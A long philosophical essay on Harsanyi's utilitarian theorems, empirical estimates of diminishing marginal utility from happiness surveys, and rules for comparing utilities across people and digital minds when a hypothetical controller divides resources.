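The economist John Harsanyi gave a reason for adding gamble utilities in 1955. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out the three conditions of his aggregation theorem:

1. For each individual, the ranking of gambles by how good they are for that individual obeys the axioms of expected utility theory.
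2. The ranking of gambles by how good they are overall obeys the same axioms.
3. If one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

The theorem implies that the overall ranking must then follow the sum of the individuals' gamble utilities, given a suitable unit for each person's scale.

A small case shows where the addition comes from. Suppose each of two recipients will have either a good life, with a gamble utility of 1, or a neutral one, with a gamble utility of 0. In the first gamble, a coin toss decides which of them gets the good life. In the second, it decides whether both get one or neither does. Both gambles give each recipient an even chance of a good life, so they are equally good for each recipient and, by the third condition, equally good overall. If W is the overall value of an outcome,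 the second condition means that

½W(1, 0) + ½W(0, 1) = ½W(1, 1) + ½W(0, 0).

If we set W(0, 0) at zero, then W(1, 1) = W(1, 0) + W(0, 1). The value of two good lives is the value of the first recipient's good life plus that of the second's.

Someone who cares about equality may object that the second gamble always leaves the recipients equally well off, while the first never does. Greaves notes that people who value equality of well-being for its own sake have a principled reason to reject the third condition. Peter Diamond's argument for fair chances is instead an objection to the second condition.

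Harsanyi's second argument concerns an impartial observer, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as deciding for society as if she had an equal chance of becoming anyone in it. If she follows expected utility theory, she ranks societies by the average of the utilities she might have. With two recipients, an 80/20 division gives her an even chance of 80 or 20 units. If she ranks gambles by the expected value of ln x, she considers this as good as a certain 40 units, so she prefers the 50 that equal shares would guarantee. Her caution about risk therefore gives her a reason to favor equality. Rawls also asked what people would choose without knowing their place in society, but he had them choose the arrangement with the best worst outcome.

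### Whether the gamble scale measures well-being

Sen and the economist John Weymark deny that these theorems support utilitarianism, even if all the theorems' conditions hold. A utilitarian controller adds up well-being, but the sums in the theorems are of gamble utilities. To connect the two, Harsanyi needs a further premise, that the gamble scale measures well-being, so that a gain twice as large in gamble utility is also twice as large in well-being. Philosophers call this premise Bernoulli's hypothesis, after Daniel Bernoulli.

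Without that premise, the theorem can count against utilitarianism. In the worked case, a recipient's well-being is x and its gamble utility is ln x. If that utility correctly ranks gambles by how good they are for the recipient, Harsanyi's sum is a sum of logarithms of well-being. That sum gives more weight to gains for the badly off, as the priority view does, so a utilitarian would have to reject it. Greaves concludes more generally that if well-being has its own scale, different from the gamble scale, Harsanyi has proved utilitarianism false.

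Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) report that Sen thought one of Harsanyi's two theorems was about utilitarianism only "in a rather limited sense". He found the other more informative, but still "primarily a representation theorem", meaning a result about how a ranking can be written in numbers. According to Fleurbaey and Mongin, economists who disliked utilitarianism on other grounds tended to accept Sen's criticism without examining it further, while those who used utilitarian methods made little effort to answer it. *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism* (Weymark, 2012) describes both of Harsanyi's results as defences of "weighted" utilitarian rules. Each person's gamble scale has its own arbitrary unit, so the results don't settle how one person's gains compare with another's.

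Harsanyi and Sen argued about the missing premise without making much progress. Harsanyi thought that a planner was only disguising utilitarianism if he used people's gamble utilities to choose policies but refused to call them measures of welfare. Sen imagined a critic asking what Sen's welfare numbers meant if they didn't come from gambles. Sen replied that they came from introspection, as he presumed the critic's did.

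Greaves defends Harsanyi by arguing that the dispute is about what "well-being" means. She suggests that before decision theory, people used the word precisely enough to say which of two lives went better, but perhaps not precisely enough to say that one improvement was twice as large as another. She compares this to asking whether a cubic box that is "twice as big" needs a doorway twice as wide. It does if the phrase means twice the length, but not if it means twice the volume, and ordinary use of "big" doesn't settle which is meant. On this reading, Harsanyi chose one acceptable meaning of "well-being" and showed that utilitarianism is true under it.

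She considers three ways to build a scale without gambles, and doubts each of them:

- **Counting steps.** If well-being is happiness, the distance between two states could be the number of distinguishable levels of happiness between them. But there might be many such levels between two states that people regard as almost equally good.
- **Measuring the brain.** If happiness turned out to depend on the firing rate of certain neurons, that rate could serve as the scale. No one knows whether the brain contains a suitable quantity, or whether equal differences in it would matter equally.
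- **Adding parts of a life.** If health, housing and education each contributed separately to well-being, only certain scales would allow those contributions to be added. But the benefit of a large house may depend on how healthy its owner is.

The gamble scale has the advantage of coming from judgments about how much outcomes matter. If a 50% chance of one improvement is worth giving up the certainty of another, that is some evidence of their relative importance.

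Greaves's defence makes Harsanyi's theorem more useful to utilitarians, but it changes the meaning of the case for equal shares. If the gamble scale defines the size of a gain, then to say that a recipient's hundredth unit benefits it less than its first is to say something about which gambles are good for it. The smaller benefit is no longer a separate fact about hunger or comfort that explains the recipient's caution. Greaves could also reject the worked case, because on this view nothing would make it true that well-being is x while the correct gamble scale is ln x.

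The case is harder to dismiss if the resource is time. Suppose each unit keeps a recipient alive for another year, and each year is as good as the last. Eighty such years seem to contain twice as much well-being as 40, even if the recipient would choose a guaranteed 40 years over a coin toss between 80 and 20. This applies Greaves's third method to the years of a life. It works only if each year contributes to well-being independently of the others, which someone who thinks the shape of a whole life matters would deny.

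There is another way to keep Bernoulli's hypothesis. The first condition of the theorem concerns how good a gamble is for someone, which may differ from how much they want to take it. If a gamble is exactly as good for a recipient as the average well-being it offers, the hypothesis is true by definition, and a recipient that gains equally from every unit but gambles by ln x is more cautious than is good for it. The controller should then use x, not ln x, to measure well-being when dividing the stock. But it cannot learn how fast gains in well-being diminish by watching what people insure or bet on, unless they take the gambles that are best for them.

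In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005), Weymark later accepted that the philosophers John Broome and Mathias Risse had identified a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had overlooked, but he didn't think this was enough to answer their objection. For the controller, the dispute matters most when recipients are cautious for reasons unrelated to how much each unit benefits them.

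### Estimates from reported happiness

A more direct approach is to ask people how happy they are and compare the answers with their incomes. Layard and colleagues prefer this method because they want to measure utility as people experience it. People's choices depend on their forecasts of how outcomes will feel, and those forecasts are often wrong.

The data came from six large surveys covering more than 50 countries between 1972 and 2005, with about 212,000 responses. Two of the surveys, in Germany and Britain, covered the same people year after year. Respondents typically rated their happiness or satisfaction with life from 0 to 10, and the researchers converted other scales to this range. They included only people aged 30 to 55 and excluded the most extreme 5 per cent of incomes at each end, after allowing for characteristics such as education.

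For each survey, they tried values of η from 0 to 3 and found the one that best fitted the relationship between household income and reported happiness, after accounting for age, sex, education, employment and marital status. The six estimates ranged from 1.19 to 1.34, and the combined estimate was 1.26 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.16 to 1.37). Results for men and women, younger and older people, and different levels of education were consistent with that figure.

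Happy people may earn more because they are happy, which would exaggerate the effect of money. When Layard and colleagues compared the same people across years, the link between income and satisfaction was about a third weaker, but the shape of the curve was similar. They think errors in reported income at least partly explain why the link was weaker.

Another limitation is that the study compares richer and poorer people within the same country and year, so part of the apparent benefit of income may come from being ahead of others. A controller couldn't give everyone that part of the benefit by raising everyone's share.

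"Happiness" can also mean a person's judgment of their life or their day-to-day mood. *The increasing cost of happiness* reports that a large financial gain greatly improved people's view of their lives but had little effect on their emotions. According to *Money Does Not Always Buy Happiness, but Are Richer People Less Happy*, an American study found no improvement in daily emotional well-being above about $75,000 a year, although people with higher incomes still rated their lives more highly. Some studies of how people spend their time found no relationship between income and daily happiness. If that held for all recipients, moving money between them would not change total daily happiness.

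Daniel Kahneman and Matthew Killingsworth had reached conflicting conclusions about whether happiness plateaus at high incomes, so they investigated the question with Barbara Mellers in 2023. *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated* (Arslan, 2024) summarises their findings. On average, happiness rises linearly with the logarithm of income, which corresponds to η = 1 if the happiness scale is accurate. Among the unhappiest 20 per cent, however, it levels off once household income passes $100,000.

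Arslan questions the second finding. The researchers took the $100,000 threshold from Kahneman's earlier work instead of estimating it from Killingsworth's data. They fitted separate lines above and below it, which allowed happiness to jump at the threshold. A sudden jump at $100,000 among the unhappiest people doesn't fit a gradual levelling off. The average relationship therefore has more support than the exact income at which money stops helping unhappy people.

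Other estimates come from how people spread their spending over time. Someone whose marginal utility falls quickly will want steady spending, and won't postpone much of it when interest rates rise. Pooling 158 studies from the United States and Britain, most of which used this method, gives an average η of 1.61, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.18 to 2.05. But about a quarter of the estimates based on spending over time are above 5, and about a seventh are negative, which would mean that marginal utility rises with income.

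The table shows what the three values imply if everyone has the same benefit function. As before, the last column gives the equal share that would produce as much utility as an 80/20 division of 100 units.

| η | Value of an extra dollar at $10,000 compared with $100,000 | Equal share matching 80/20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 10 times | 40.0 |
| 1.26 | 18 times | 37.6 |
| 1.61 | 41 times | 34.7 |

For identical recipients, the choice among these values changes how much utility is lost when the division is unequal, but not which division is best. The values may not all estimate the same thing, since the pooled figure relies mainly on spending decisions and the two happiness results rely on answers to questions. An average across methods is useful only if they measure the same quantity. Hammitt (2026), in *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals*, argues that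 there is no objective way to compare differences in well-being between people. Each method requires strong assumptions that researchers don't always recognise, so governments that give extra weight to poor people's gains have to use judgment in choosing the weights.

### Bent and relabelled scales

The economist Andrew Oswald pointed out in 2008 that surveys combine two relationships, one between income and happiness and another between happiness and the number a person reports. If happiness rose in a straight line with income but people crowded their answers together near the top of the scale, reported happiness would still level off. Oswald looked for this crowding in people's ratings of their own height, which researchers can measure directly, and found that the ratings rose roughly in line with actual height.

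Ratings of other things do not always rise in proportion to the quantity rated. Layard and colleagues describe an experiment in which people rated the length of noises from 1 to 7. As the noises got longer, the ratings rose by less and less. When the scale had no upper limit, the ratings were roughly proportional to the true length.

Layard and colleagues tested their own data for a similar effect. When they allowed the distance between neighbouring answers to vary, their estimate of η fell from 1.26 to 1.23. They also looked at the year-to-year variation in a person's answers that changes in their circumstances couldn't explain. This variation was smaller among people who reported high satisfaction, which suggests that a point near the top of the scale covers a larger change in happiness than a point lower down. When they stretched the scale to make the variation equal throughout, the estimate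 fell from 1.26 to 1.24.

The correction is small because income has a small effect on the answers. In the six surveys, doubling the average income raises reported happiness by only 0.2 to 0.5 points on the ten-point scale. Even if the full scale is noticeably curved, such a short section of it is nearly straight.

The economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang raised a broader objection in 2019. Answers such as "very happy" and "pretty happy" have an order but no fixed distance between them, so researchers choose the distances when they assign numbers. Choosing different numbers in the same order can reverse a conclusion.

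Suppose everyone in one group is "pretty happy", while half of another group are "very happy" and half are "not too happy". If we score the answers 0, 1 and 2 from lowest to highest, the two groups have the same average. With scores of 0, 1 and 3, the divided group has the higher average, and with 0, 2 and 3, the other group does.

Relabelling the points on a happiness scale can also remove diminishing marginal utility. Suppose people with incomes of $25,000, $50,000 and $100,000 report happiness of 5, 6 and 7. The second increase in income is twice as large as the first but adds the same amount of happiness, so marginal utility falls. If an answer of 7 stands for a happiness of 8, each dollar adds the same amount, and if it stands for 9, marginal utility rises.

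Layard and colleagues admit that the data can't rule this out without an assumption about how income and other influences combine to produce true utility, and they assume that the effects add together. Evidence from outside the scale suggests that the answers mean something. People's friends give similar ratings, brain activity matches the reports to some extent, and reported happiness predicts decisions such as leaving a job. Ng (2008), in *Happiness studies*, thinks many economists may be too sceptical of happiness data, although he accepts that the reliability and comparability of the results are open to question.

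None of this evidence shows that the steps on the scale are equal, but they would have to be extremely unequal for the surveys to be consistent with constant marginal utility. In the German data, doubling an income near the average raises reported satisfaction by about 0.4 points. For every dollar to add the same amount of happiness, each point on the scale would have to represent about six times as much happiness as the point below it. The step from 9 to 10 would then represent about 13 million times as much happiness as the step from 0 to 1. Bond and Lang's objection is therefore much stronger against close comparisons between groups than against the general claim that happiness rises more slowly at higher incomes.

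### Knowledge and achievement

If knowledge, achievement and friendship are good in themselves, the fact that people get bored with them is no reason to expect each addition to be worth less. A mathematician's tenth important theorem may contribute as much to her life as her first, or more if it completes a theory that the others began.

The controller still has to consider how many resources each achievement takes. Suppose a recipient with x units can prove √x theorems, because it starts with the easy ones, and each theorem adds 1 to its well-being. The benefit function is then √x, so equal shares are best for identical recipients, even though the value of a theorem never falls. If every theorem takes the same amount of resources, the function is linear and every division produces the same total. If early discoveries make later ones easier, the function may be convex, in which case the controller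 should concentrate its resources.

Knowledge is also easier to share than food. Suppose two recipients have 100 units of resources between them, and a discovery takes one of them 80 units to make and the other 20 to learn about. An 80/20 division leaves both with the knowledge, while equal shares leave neither with it. But if making the discovery is valuable in itself, the researcher gets a benefit that the other can't get by reading about it.

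These examples depend on a way to count units of knowledge or achievement. Counting theorems gives a minor result the same weight as a major one, and weighting them by importance requires a scale of importance. Greaves's question about boxes that are "twice as big" applies here too. Until someone says what makes one achievement twice as valuable as another, the claim that the value of achievement doesn't diminish is no more precise than the claim that it does.

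### Beyond human incomes

The estimates of η describe people with ordinary incomes, and there is less evidence toward both ends of that range. Layard and colleagues excluded the extremes partly because they saw no clear relationship between income and happiness there. In a 2025 article from the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, the economist Daniel Acland recommends that governments limit the weights they give to gains at incomes below about $14,000 and above about $140,000 a year, after taxes and benefits and adjusted for household size. About 85 per cent of American households fall between those limits, and he says academics know little about the marginal utility of income outside them.

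A singleton might hand out shares millions or billions of times larger, and small differences in η would then matter a lot. At η = 1, every doubling of a share adds the same amount of utility, so a trillionfold increase, which is about 40 doublings, adds about 40 times as much as the first doubling. At η = 1.26, each doubling adds only about 84 per cent as much as the one before, and even infinitely many would add just over six times as much as the first. At η = 0.9, 40 doublings would add about 209 times as much as the first. The smallest of the six happiness surveys is consistent with all three values, since its confidence interval runs from 0.87 to 1.52.

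The estimates are an even weaker guide to minds that don't share human boredom, tolerance or physical limits. With η = 1.26, the formula for efficient recipients would give 27 of 100 units to the digital mind that is 120 times as efficient as a human. But the 1.26 comes from surveys of people aged 30 to 55, and those surveys are not evidence that the digital mind's benefits would diminish at the same rate.

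## Putting different recipients' utilities on one scale

To add utilities, a controller needs a common unit as well as the shape of each recipient's utility curve. If B's choices among gambles fit a utility of √x for x units, they fit 10√x equally well, because the unit of the scale is arbitrary. But using 10√x instead of √x can greatly change B's share.

In the earlier case, A's utility from x units was x and B's was √x. B got only 0.25 units out of 100, because at that point its marginal utility, 1/(2√x), falls to A's constant marginal utility of 1. If the controller instead writes B's utility as 10√x, B gets 25 units, and with 20√x it gets all 100.

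Suppose one unit on B's utility scale counts as w units on A's. B then gets w²/4 units of the resource, up to a limit of 100. The whole division depends on w, which can't be inferred from any choice either recipient makes for itself. Even Bentham, whose argument for equality depends on adding up happiness, recognized this difficulty. Binmore (2009), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, quotes his remark that one might as well "pretend to add 20 apples to 20 pears".

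A controller maximizing total utility has to compare recipients' gains in utility, not their levels. Adding 50 to B's scale would raise the total by 50 under every division, so the best division would stay the same. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, gives the example of someone with a spare ticket to a Mozart concert who wonders which friend would enjoy it most. The answer depends on how much the concert would add to each friend's evening, and the happiest friend may not be the one who gains most. Under maximin, the controller has to compare levels to identify who is worst off.

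A controller that could compare recipients' levels of utility could also compare their gains. Suppose A with 10 units is as well off as B with 4, and A with 28 is as well off as B with 25. The improvement from the lower level to the higher one is 18 on A's scale and 3 on B's, so w is 6 and B gets 9 units. Two matching points are enough to convert one scale to the other, just as the freezing and boiling points of water are enough to convert Celsius to Fahrenheit, but it is hard to find any matching points.

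### Robbins's objection

In *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, the British economist Lionel Robbins (1932) denied that science could compare different people's satisfaction. If two people disagree about which of two goods A prefers, he argued, they can ask A or watch what A buys. But if they disagree about whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 than B gets from £2,000, testing A's and B's blood would be "a test of blood, not satisfaction", and asking them wouldn't help either, since each may claim to get more.

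In the nineteenth century, the economist William Stanley Jevons similarly remarked that one mind may, for all we know, be a thousand times more susceptible than another (quoted in Narens and Luce, 1983). If all of someone's feelings were a thousand times stronger, that person would still make the same choices, because they would rank any two options the same way.

Robbins imagined a visitor from another civilisation who claims that members of his caste get ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as members of a lower caste. Robbins wrote that we could call this view hateful, but we couldn't prove it wrong or prove our own assumption of equal capacity right. If the visitor were right and utility had a curvature of 0.5, an agent dividing 100 units between one member of each caste to maximise total utility would give 99 to the member of the higher caste.

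Mises Wire's *The Problem of Measuring the Utility Gained from Taxes* quotes Robbins's 1938 reply to a critic, in which he called himself a provisional utilitarian and said that people should go on assuming equal capacity for satisfaction. He only wanted economists to admit that the assumption was ethical and came from outside their science. The article uses the reply to correct the common belief that he banned comparisons of utility between people from economics. Murray Rothbard, an economist of the Austrian school, thought Robbins still conceded too much. He argued in *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics* that "equal capacity" has no meaning without a unit of satisfaction, so nobody can assume it, even on ethical grounds.

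### Shared psychology and imagined lives

Ng (2024), in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, replies to Rothbard with an extreme case. Most people would agree that one person's preference for a harmless ant bite over being thrown into boiling water is at least a hundred times as strong as another person's preference for not being bitten at all over the same ant bite. If that comparison makes sense, Rothbard is wrong to call such comparisons meaningless, and finer ones are difficult but still meaningful.

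People enjoy different things because their genes, education and experience differ. Harsanyi argues that we can still compare their utilities because the same psychological laws determine how these factors affect everyone's enjoyment. If we knew those laws and a person's characteristics, we could work out that person's utility in any situation. In practice we guess, often by imagining ourselves in someone else's position with their tastes, and we make mistakes, especially about people from very different cultures. Harsanyi admits that he might never find out whether admirers of some esoteric abstract art really enjoy it or are deceiving themselves.

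This is a good answer to the visitor. If the two castes have the same kind of brain, nothing would explain a tenfold difference in satisfaction, so we have as much reason to reject it as any other difference without a cause. But shared laws are less helpful when recipients are physically different, because the controller can't use them to compare a human's enjoyment with that of a digital mind with another design.

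Another approach is to consult Harsanyi's impartial observer. She compares being A with 80 units and being B with 20, so her choices imply an exchange rate between their utilities. If she thinks A's and B's lives would be equally good when both have nothing and when both have 100 units, w is 10 and B gets 25 units. If she thinks the 100 units would improve B's life half as much as A's, w is 5 and B gets 6.25. Harsanyi assumed that all such observers would agree, but *Fair Utilitarianism* reports that this assumption is much disputed. If they disagree, the division depends on which observer the controller consults.

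### Giving everyone the same range

The controller can avoid these judgments by setting every recipient's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1. *Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon and Mertens, 1999) studies the rule that adds up utilities on these scales. In the example, each recipient does worst with nothing and best with 100 units, so A's utility becomes x/100 and B's becomes √x/10. That makes w equal to 10, so B gets 25 units instead of the 0.25 it got under the original scales, although nothing about either recipient has changed.

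Under zero-one scaling, recipients don't get a larger share because their utility function is a constant multiple of someone else's. If one recipient's utility is 2√x and the other's is √x, both become √x/10 and each gets 50 units. The same would be true if the multiplier were a million, so a utility monster that differs from others only in how intense its pleasures are would get an ordinary share. Sen's disabled person would get half the stock instead of a fifth.

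However, a recipient whose benefits don't diminish as it gets more still has an advantage. A gets 75 units to B's 25 because its last unit benefits it as much as its first. If A's benefits rose as x², it would get about 93 units. A recipient that is easily satisfied gets little of the stock but can still get all it wants. Suppose A's benefits are linear, as before, and B benefits equally from each of its first ten units and not at all from any more. Each of those ten units would move B a tenth of the way up its scale but would move A only a hundredth of the way up its own, so the controller would give B ten units and A the other 90.

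Dhillon and Mertens derive the rule from weakened versions of axioms proposed by the economist Kenneth Arrow. One of Arrow's axioms requires the choice between two outcomes to depend only on how people rank those two. Dhillon and Mertens drop the part that prevents the strength of people's preferences from counting. A gamble scale measures the strength of a preference between two outcomes only by comparing them with other outcomes, so the choice between the two has to depend on those other outcomes as well.

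As a result, an option that nobody would choose can change the division. Suppose the controller could torture B, and B considers this as far below getting nothing as getting 100 units is above it. B's scale now covers twice the distance, so w falls from 10 to 5 and B's share falls from 25 units to 6.25. A larger stock also changes the exchange rate. Without the torture option, B gets a quarter of any stock, so w is 1,000 when the stock is a million units. The same improvement in B's life then counts for a hundred times as much, relative to A's, as it did with 100 units.

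The rule also fails for many utility curves that economists use. If B's utility is ln x, it falls without limit as B's share approaches zero, so B has no worst outcome to set at 0. The controller could guarantee everyone a minimum, but the division would then depend on the minimum chosen. With A's utility still equal to x, guaranteeing one unit gives B about 21 units, and guaranteeing a hundredth of a unit gives B about 11.

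### Giving everyone equal say

Amartya Sen argued in 1970 that zero-one scaling was only one of several rules that look equally fair. The controller could instead make the distance from the worst outcome to the average one, or from the average to the best, the same for every recipient. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (2020), MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord reply that some of these rules are better than others at giving each party equal influence over the result. They write mainly about rival moral theories but think their arguments also apply to people.

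They favour equalising the variance, a measure of how widely a recipient's utilities spread around their average. To apply this rule to A and B, the controller needs to know how likely each share is. If every share from 0 to 100 is equally likely, A's utility has a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 28.9. B's average utility is 6.67 and the average of its square is 50, so the variance is 50 − 44.4 = 5.6 and the standard deviation is 2.36. Dividing 28.9 by 2.36 gives a w of 12.2, so B gets 37.5 units.

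| What the controller makes equal | A's figure | B's figure | w | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original scales) | – | – | 1 | 0.25 |
| Average minus worst | 50 | 6.67 | 7.5 | 14.1 |
| Best minus worst (zero-one) | 100 | 10 | 10 | 25 |
| Standard deviation (variance rule) | 28.9 | 2.36 | 12.2 | 37.5 |
| Average gap between two random shares | 33.3 | 2.67 | 12.5 | 39.1 |
| Average distance from the median | 25 | 1.95 | 12.8 | 41.0 |
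| Best minus average | 50 | 3.33 | 15 | 56.3 |

MacAskill and colleagues reject the two rules that measure from the average to either the best or the worst outcome. If one party has many good outcomes and a few terrible ones, and another party's scale is the exact reverse, equal say should give both the same influence, but each of these rules favours one over the other.

Their argument for variance is geometric. With two options, a recipient's utilities can be plotted as a point on a graph. A recipient indifferent between the options lies on the diagonal line, where both coordinates are equal, and has no influence on the choice. The further a point is from that line, the more influence the recipient has, and this distance is proportional to the standard deviation of the recipient's utilities. The same holds for any finite number of options.

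The result depends on measuring distance in the ordinary way. MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge that other definitions of distance lead to zero-one scaling or the rule based on the median. Their second argument is based on how much a recipient would gain from slightly more voting power, and it supports using either variance or the average gap between two random shares. They tentatively prefer variance because it is the only rule that follows from both arguments.

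Variance normalisation is less sensitive to unlikely extremes. If B has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being tortured, B's share falls only from 37.5 units to 35.8. The rule also works when B's utility is ln x, in which case B gets 28.9 units. But it fails when the curvature η is 1.5 or more, because the variance becomes infinite, and one of the pooled estimates for humans was 1.61. The result also depends on which shares the controller considers possible. If the controller rules out shares above 50 and treats the rest as equally likely, B gets 18.75 units instead of 37.5.

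The controller can't avoid that dependence by rescaling for each decision. With only two options, either rule gives each recipient's preferred option the same lead, so adding up the scores amounts to a majority vote. Suppose three recipients could get 60/30/10, 10/60/30 or 30/10/60. Two of them prefer the second division to the first, two prefer the third to the second, and two prefer the first to the third, so a controller comparing two divisions at a time would always find a reason to switch. MacAskill and colleagues therefore set the scales once, across all the decisions an agent might face, and accept that this is much harder in practice.

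They also distinguish three ways to interpret such a rule: as a description of how strong people's preferences really are, as a deliberate choice to ignore real differences (for instance, to stop a utility monster from having too much influence), or as a workable scale where there is no fact about whose preferences are stronger. A utilitarian who thinks there is such a fact needs the first interpretation, and equal variance is not evidence for it. Under the second, the controller knowingly gives up some well-being for fairness.

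### Thermostats and felt strength

Shulman and Bostrom object that equal-say rules ignore how complex a mind is, so a digital thermostat might count as much as a person. Suppose a thermostat has one aim, which takes one unit of energy to achieve. On a zero-one scale, that unit raises the thermostat's utility from 0 to 1, while taking it from A lowers A's utility by only 0.01. The controller would therefore supply the thermostat first, and with a hundred thermostats A would get nothing. Someone who denies that thermostats have well-being can exclude them, but must then decide which minds are complex enough to include and whether all of those count equally.

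Shulman and Bostrom's second objection is that these rules ignore emotion and the other signs we use to judge how strongly people want things. Zero-one scaling may be a sensible way to count votes, but it measures suffering poorly. If one recipient is in agony and another would merely enjoy some small comforts, it gives the agony of the first and the minor disappointment of the second the same range.

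Comparing felt intensity directly would answer both objections. Ng builds on Edgeworth's idea that the smallest increase in pleasure a person can notice is the same size for everyone. Someone who likes two spoonfuls of sugar in coffee can't taste the difference between 2 and 1.9999 spoonfuls, but would notice a large enough reduction. Psychologists have studied such thresholds since the mid-nineteenth century, according to *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market*.

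Edgeworth took the equality of these steps as a first principle, but Ng derives it from a principle about majorities. He argues that a change is an improvement if at least half of a population prefers it and nobody prefers the opposite. A benefit that half the people can notice therefore outweighs a loss too small for the other half to notice. In the limiting case, just unnoticeable gains for half the people balance just unnoticeable losses for the other half.

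With four recipients, the controller can first raise recipients 1 and 2 by one such step and lower 3 and 4 by one. It can then raise 1 and 3 by one step and lower 2 and 4 by one. Neither change makes the whole better or worse. Together they raise 1 by two steps, lower 4 by two, and leave 2 and 3 where they started. A gain of two steps for one recipient therefore balances a loss of two steps for another, whoever they are, so the controller should add up steps.

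However, this rule favours recipients with fine perception. Suppose the steps are evenly spaced on each recipient's gamble scale. If A and B can distinguish the same number of steps between having nothing and having 100 units, w is 10 and B gets 25 units. If B can distinguish twice as many, w is 20 and B gets everything. If a designer gave a digital mind a million noticeable shades of mild contentment, each shade would count as much under Ng's principle as a human's smallest noticeable relief from pain.

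### Weights from bargaining

Shulman and Bostrom's third objection to equal-say rules is that they give the same weight to someone who could do well alone as to someone who has no alternative, so the powerful may have no reason to accept the result. Setting the weights by real or hypothetical bargaining would address this.

The best-known rule of this kind, named after John Nash, picks the division with the largest product of the recipients' gains over what they would have without an agreement. If both would have nothing without one, the controller maximises (100 − y) × √y, which gives B 33.3 units. Multiplying B's scale by ten multiplies every product by ten, so B's share stays the same. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives both recipients the same fraction of the highest utility they could have had. B then gets 38.2 units, and each recipient reaches 61.8 per cent of their maximum. *Intertheoretic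 utility comparison* classes both rules as collective normalisations because they set everyone's scale together instead of one at a time.

Nash's rule gives more to recipients with more bargaining power. If A could seize 40 units without an agreement and B could seize none, B's share would fall from 33.3 to 20. Shulman and Bostrom note that super-beneficiaries couldn't claim more than their bargaining power allowed, but they think the approach comes dangerously close to "might makes right". It also gives no guidance to someone who wants to help the vulnerable regardless of their power. A singleton doesn't need anyone's consent, so its main reason to use these weights would be a promise made to powerful groups while it was being formed.

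### Lying about one's utility

Zero-one scaling stops recipients from gaining by exaggerating how intensely they enjoy things, but they can still gain by exaggerating how much they need. Suppose B claims that 99 units would satisfy it completely and that anything less would be worthless. Giving B 99 units then scores 1 for B and 0.01 for A, a total of 1.01, while giving A everything scores 1. B therefore gets 99 units instead of the 25 it would get by telling the truth.

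The same lie works under variance normalisation. If a recipient claims that only one share in a hundred would satisfy it, its reported utilities have a very small standard deviation, so the rule greatly magnifies the one difference the recipient claims to care about. If A tells the same lie, the controller can satisfy only one of the two and might as well choose at random.

*Intertheoretic utility comparison* notes that every normalisation that avoids waste and doesn't make one party a dictator is vulnerable to false reports. The controller could divide the stock equally whatever the parties report, which is safe from lies and wastes nothing if everyone always wants more, but then it wouldn't be using anyone's utility to decide who gets what.

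A controller that can inspect minds could check B's claim and find that B would benefit from far fewer than 99 units. That solves the problem of lying, but Robbins's remark about blood still applies. For two copies of the same program in the same state, the controller has no reason to use any exchange rate other than 1. For minds with different designs, the controller can see exactly how they differ, but not how much of one mind's satisfaction equals a given amount of the other's.

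Recipients might also respond to the rule by changing their own preferences. A digital mind that can edit its preferences could make itself really need 99 units, and an inspection would confirm the need. The controller could prevent this by basing each recipient's scale on what it wanted before the rule was announced. But minds created after the announcement have no earlier preferences, and their designers could choose whatever preferences the rule rewards most.

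## Giving extra weight to the worse off

If the controller has measured every recipient's well-being on a single scale, diminishing marginal utility gives it no further reason for equality, because that argument concerns how much resources add to well-being. A second loaf may add less to someone's well-being than the first, but a unit of well-being is worth the same to a person however well off they already are, because the unit is defined by its worth to them.

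MacAskill, Meissner and Chappell (2023), in *The Equality Objection*, illustrate the point with two populations of 1,000 people. In one, everyone has a well-being of 45. In the other, half have 80 and half have 20, for an average of 50. A utilitarian must prefer the unequal population. Anyone who prefers the equal one can't appeal to diminishing returns, because the well-being figures already account for them. They need a moral reason to care more about some people's well-being than others'.

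### Treating well-being like money

One utilitarian reply is that the preference for the equal population is a mistake. In *Intuitions about declining marginal utility*, Greene and Baron (2001) looked for such a mistake in two studies. Participants judged how desirable different distributions of money or life expectancy were, and were less sensitive to changes at the high end of each scale. Their ratings of the utility of individual outcomes also showed diminishing returns.

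The participants then judged distributions described by utility ratings instead of dollars or years. The ratings already allowed for diminishing returns, so a utilitarian would have added them up. But their judgments showed the same decline as before, as if utility itself had diminishing utility. One experiment found a similar pattern with gambles, where people were averse to risking utility as well as money. Greene and Baron concluded that people apply a sensible rule of thumb too broadly, and that this may account for a classic objection to utilitarianism.

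*The Equality Objection* uses a later version of this argument from Greene's 2013 book *Moral Tribes*. Greene argues that people are used to counting things like apples and money but not the quality of experiences, so when they try to imagine a distribution of well-being, they picture a distribution of stuff.

The judgments about distributions can't show by themselves that anyone made a mistake, because someone who believes that gains matter more for the badly off would also be less sensitive to changes at the top of a utility scale. The result with gambles is better evidence of a general habit, because concern for the worse off doesn't obviously apply to a gamble that affects only one person. But that result could also have arisen because participants disliked risking their well-being, or because the steps on their rating scales were unequal.

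Whether the habit is an error also depends on the standard used to judge it. In *Heuristics and biases in equity judgments*, Baron (1993) studied people's ideas of fairness from a utilitarian standpoint and looked for gaps between their goals and the decisions meant to achieve them. If one of their goals is to help the worse off first, total utility is the wrong standard.

MacAskill, Meissner and Chappell try to correct the confusion by translating their example into money. Everyone in the equal population gets $13,500, while half of the unequal population gets $10,000 and the other half gets $50,000. They think the unequal population is no longer obviously worse.

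However, $13,500 seems too low. A rise from 20 to 45 covers 25 of the 60 points between the poor and the rich. With a curvature of 1.26, the estimate from the happiness surveys, the matching income is about $18,000, and with logarithmic utility it is about $19,500. Getting $13,500 requires a curvature of about 2.6. The equal population looks considerably more attractive at $18,000 each, so the translation is persuasive partly because of the figure chosen.

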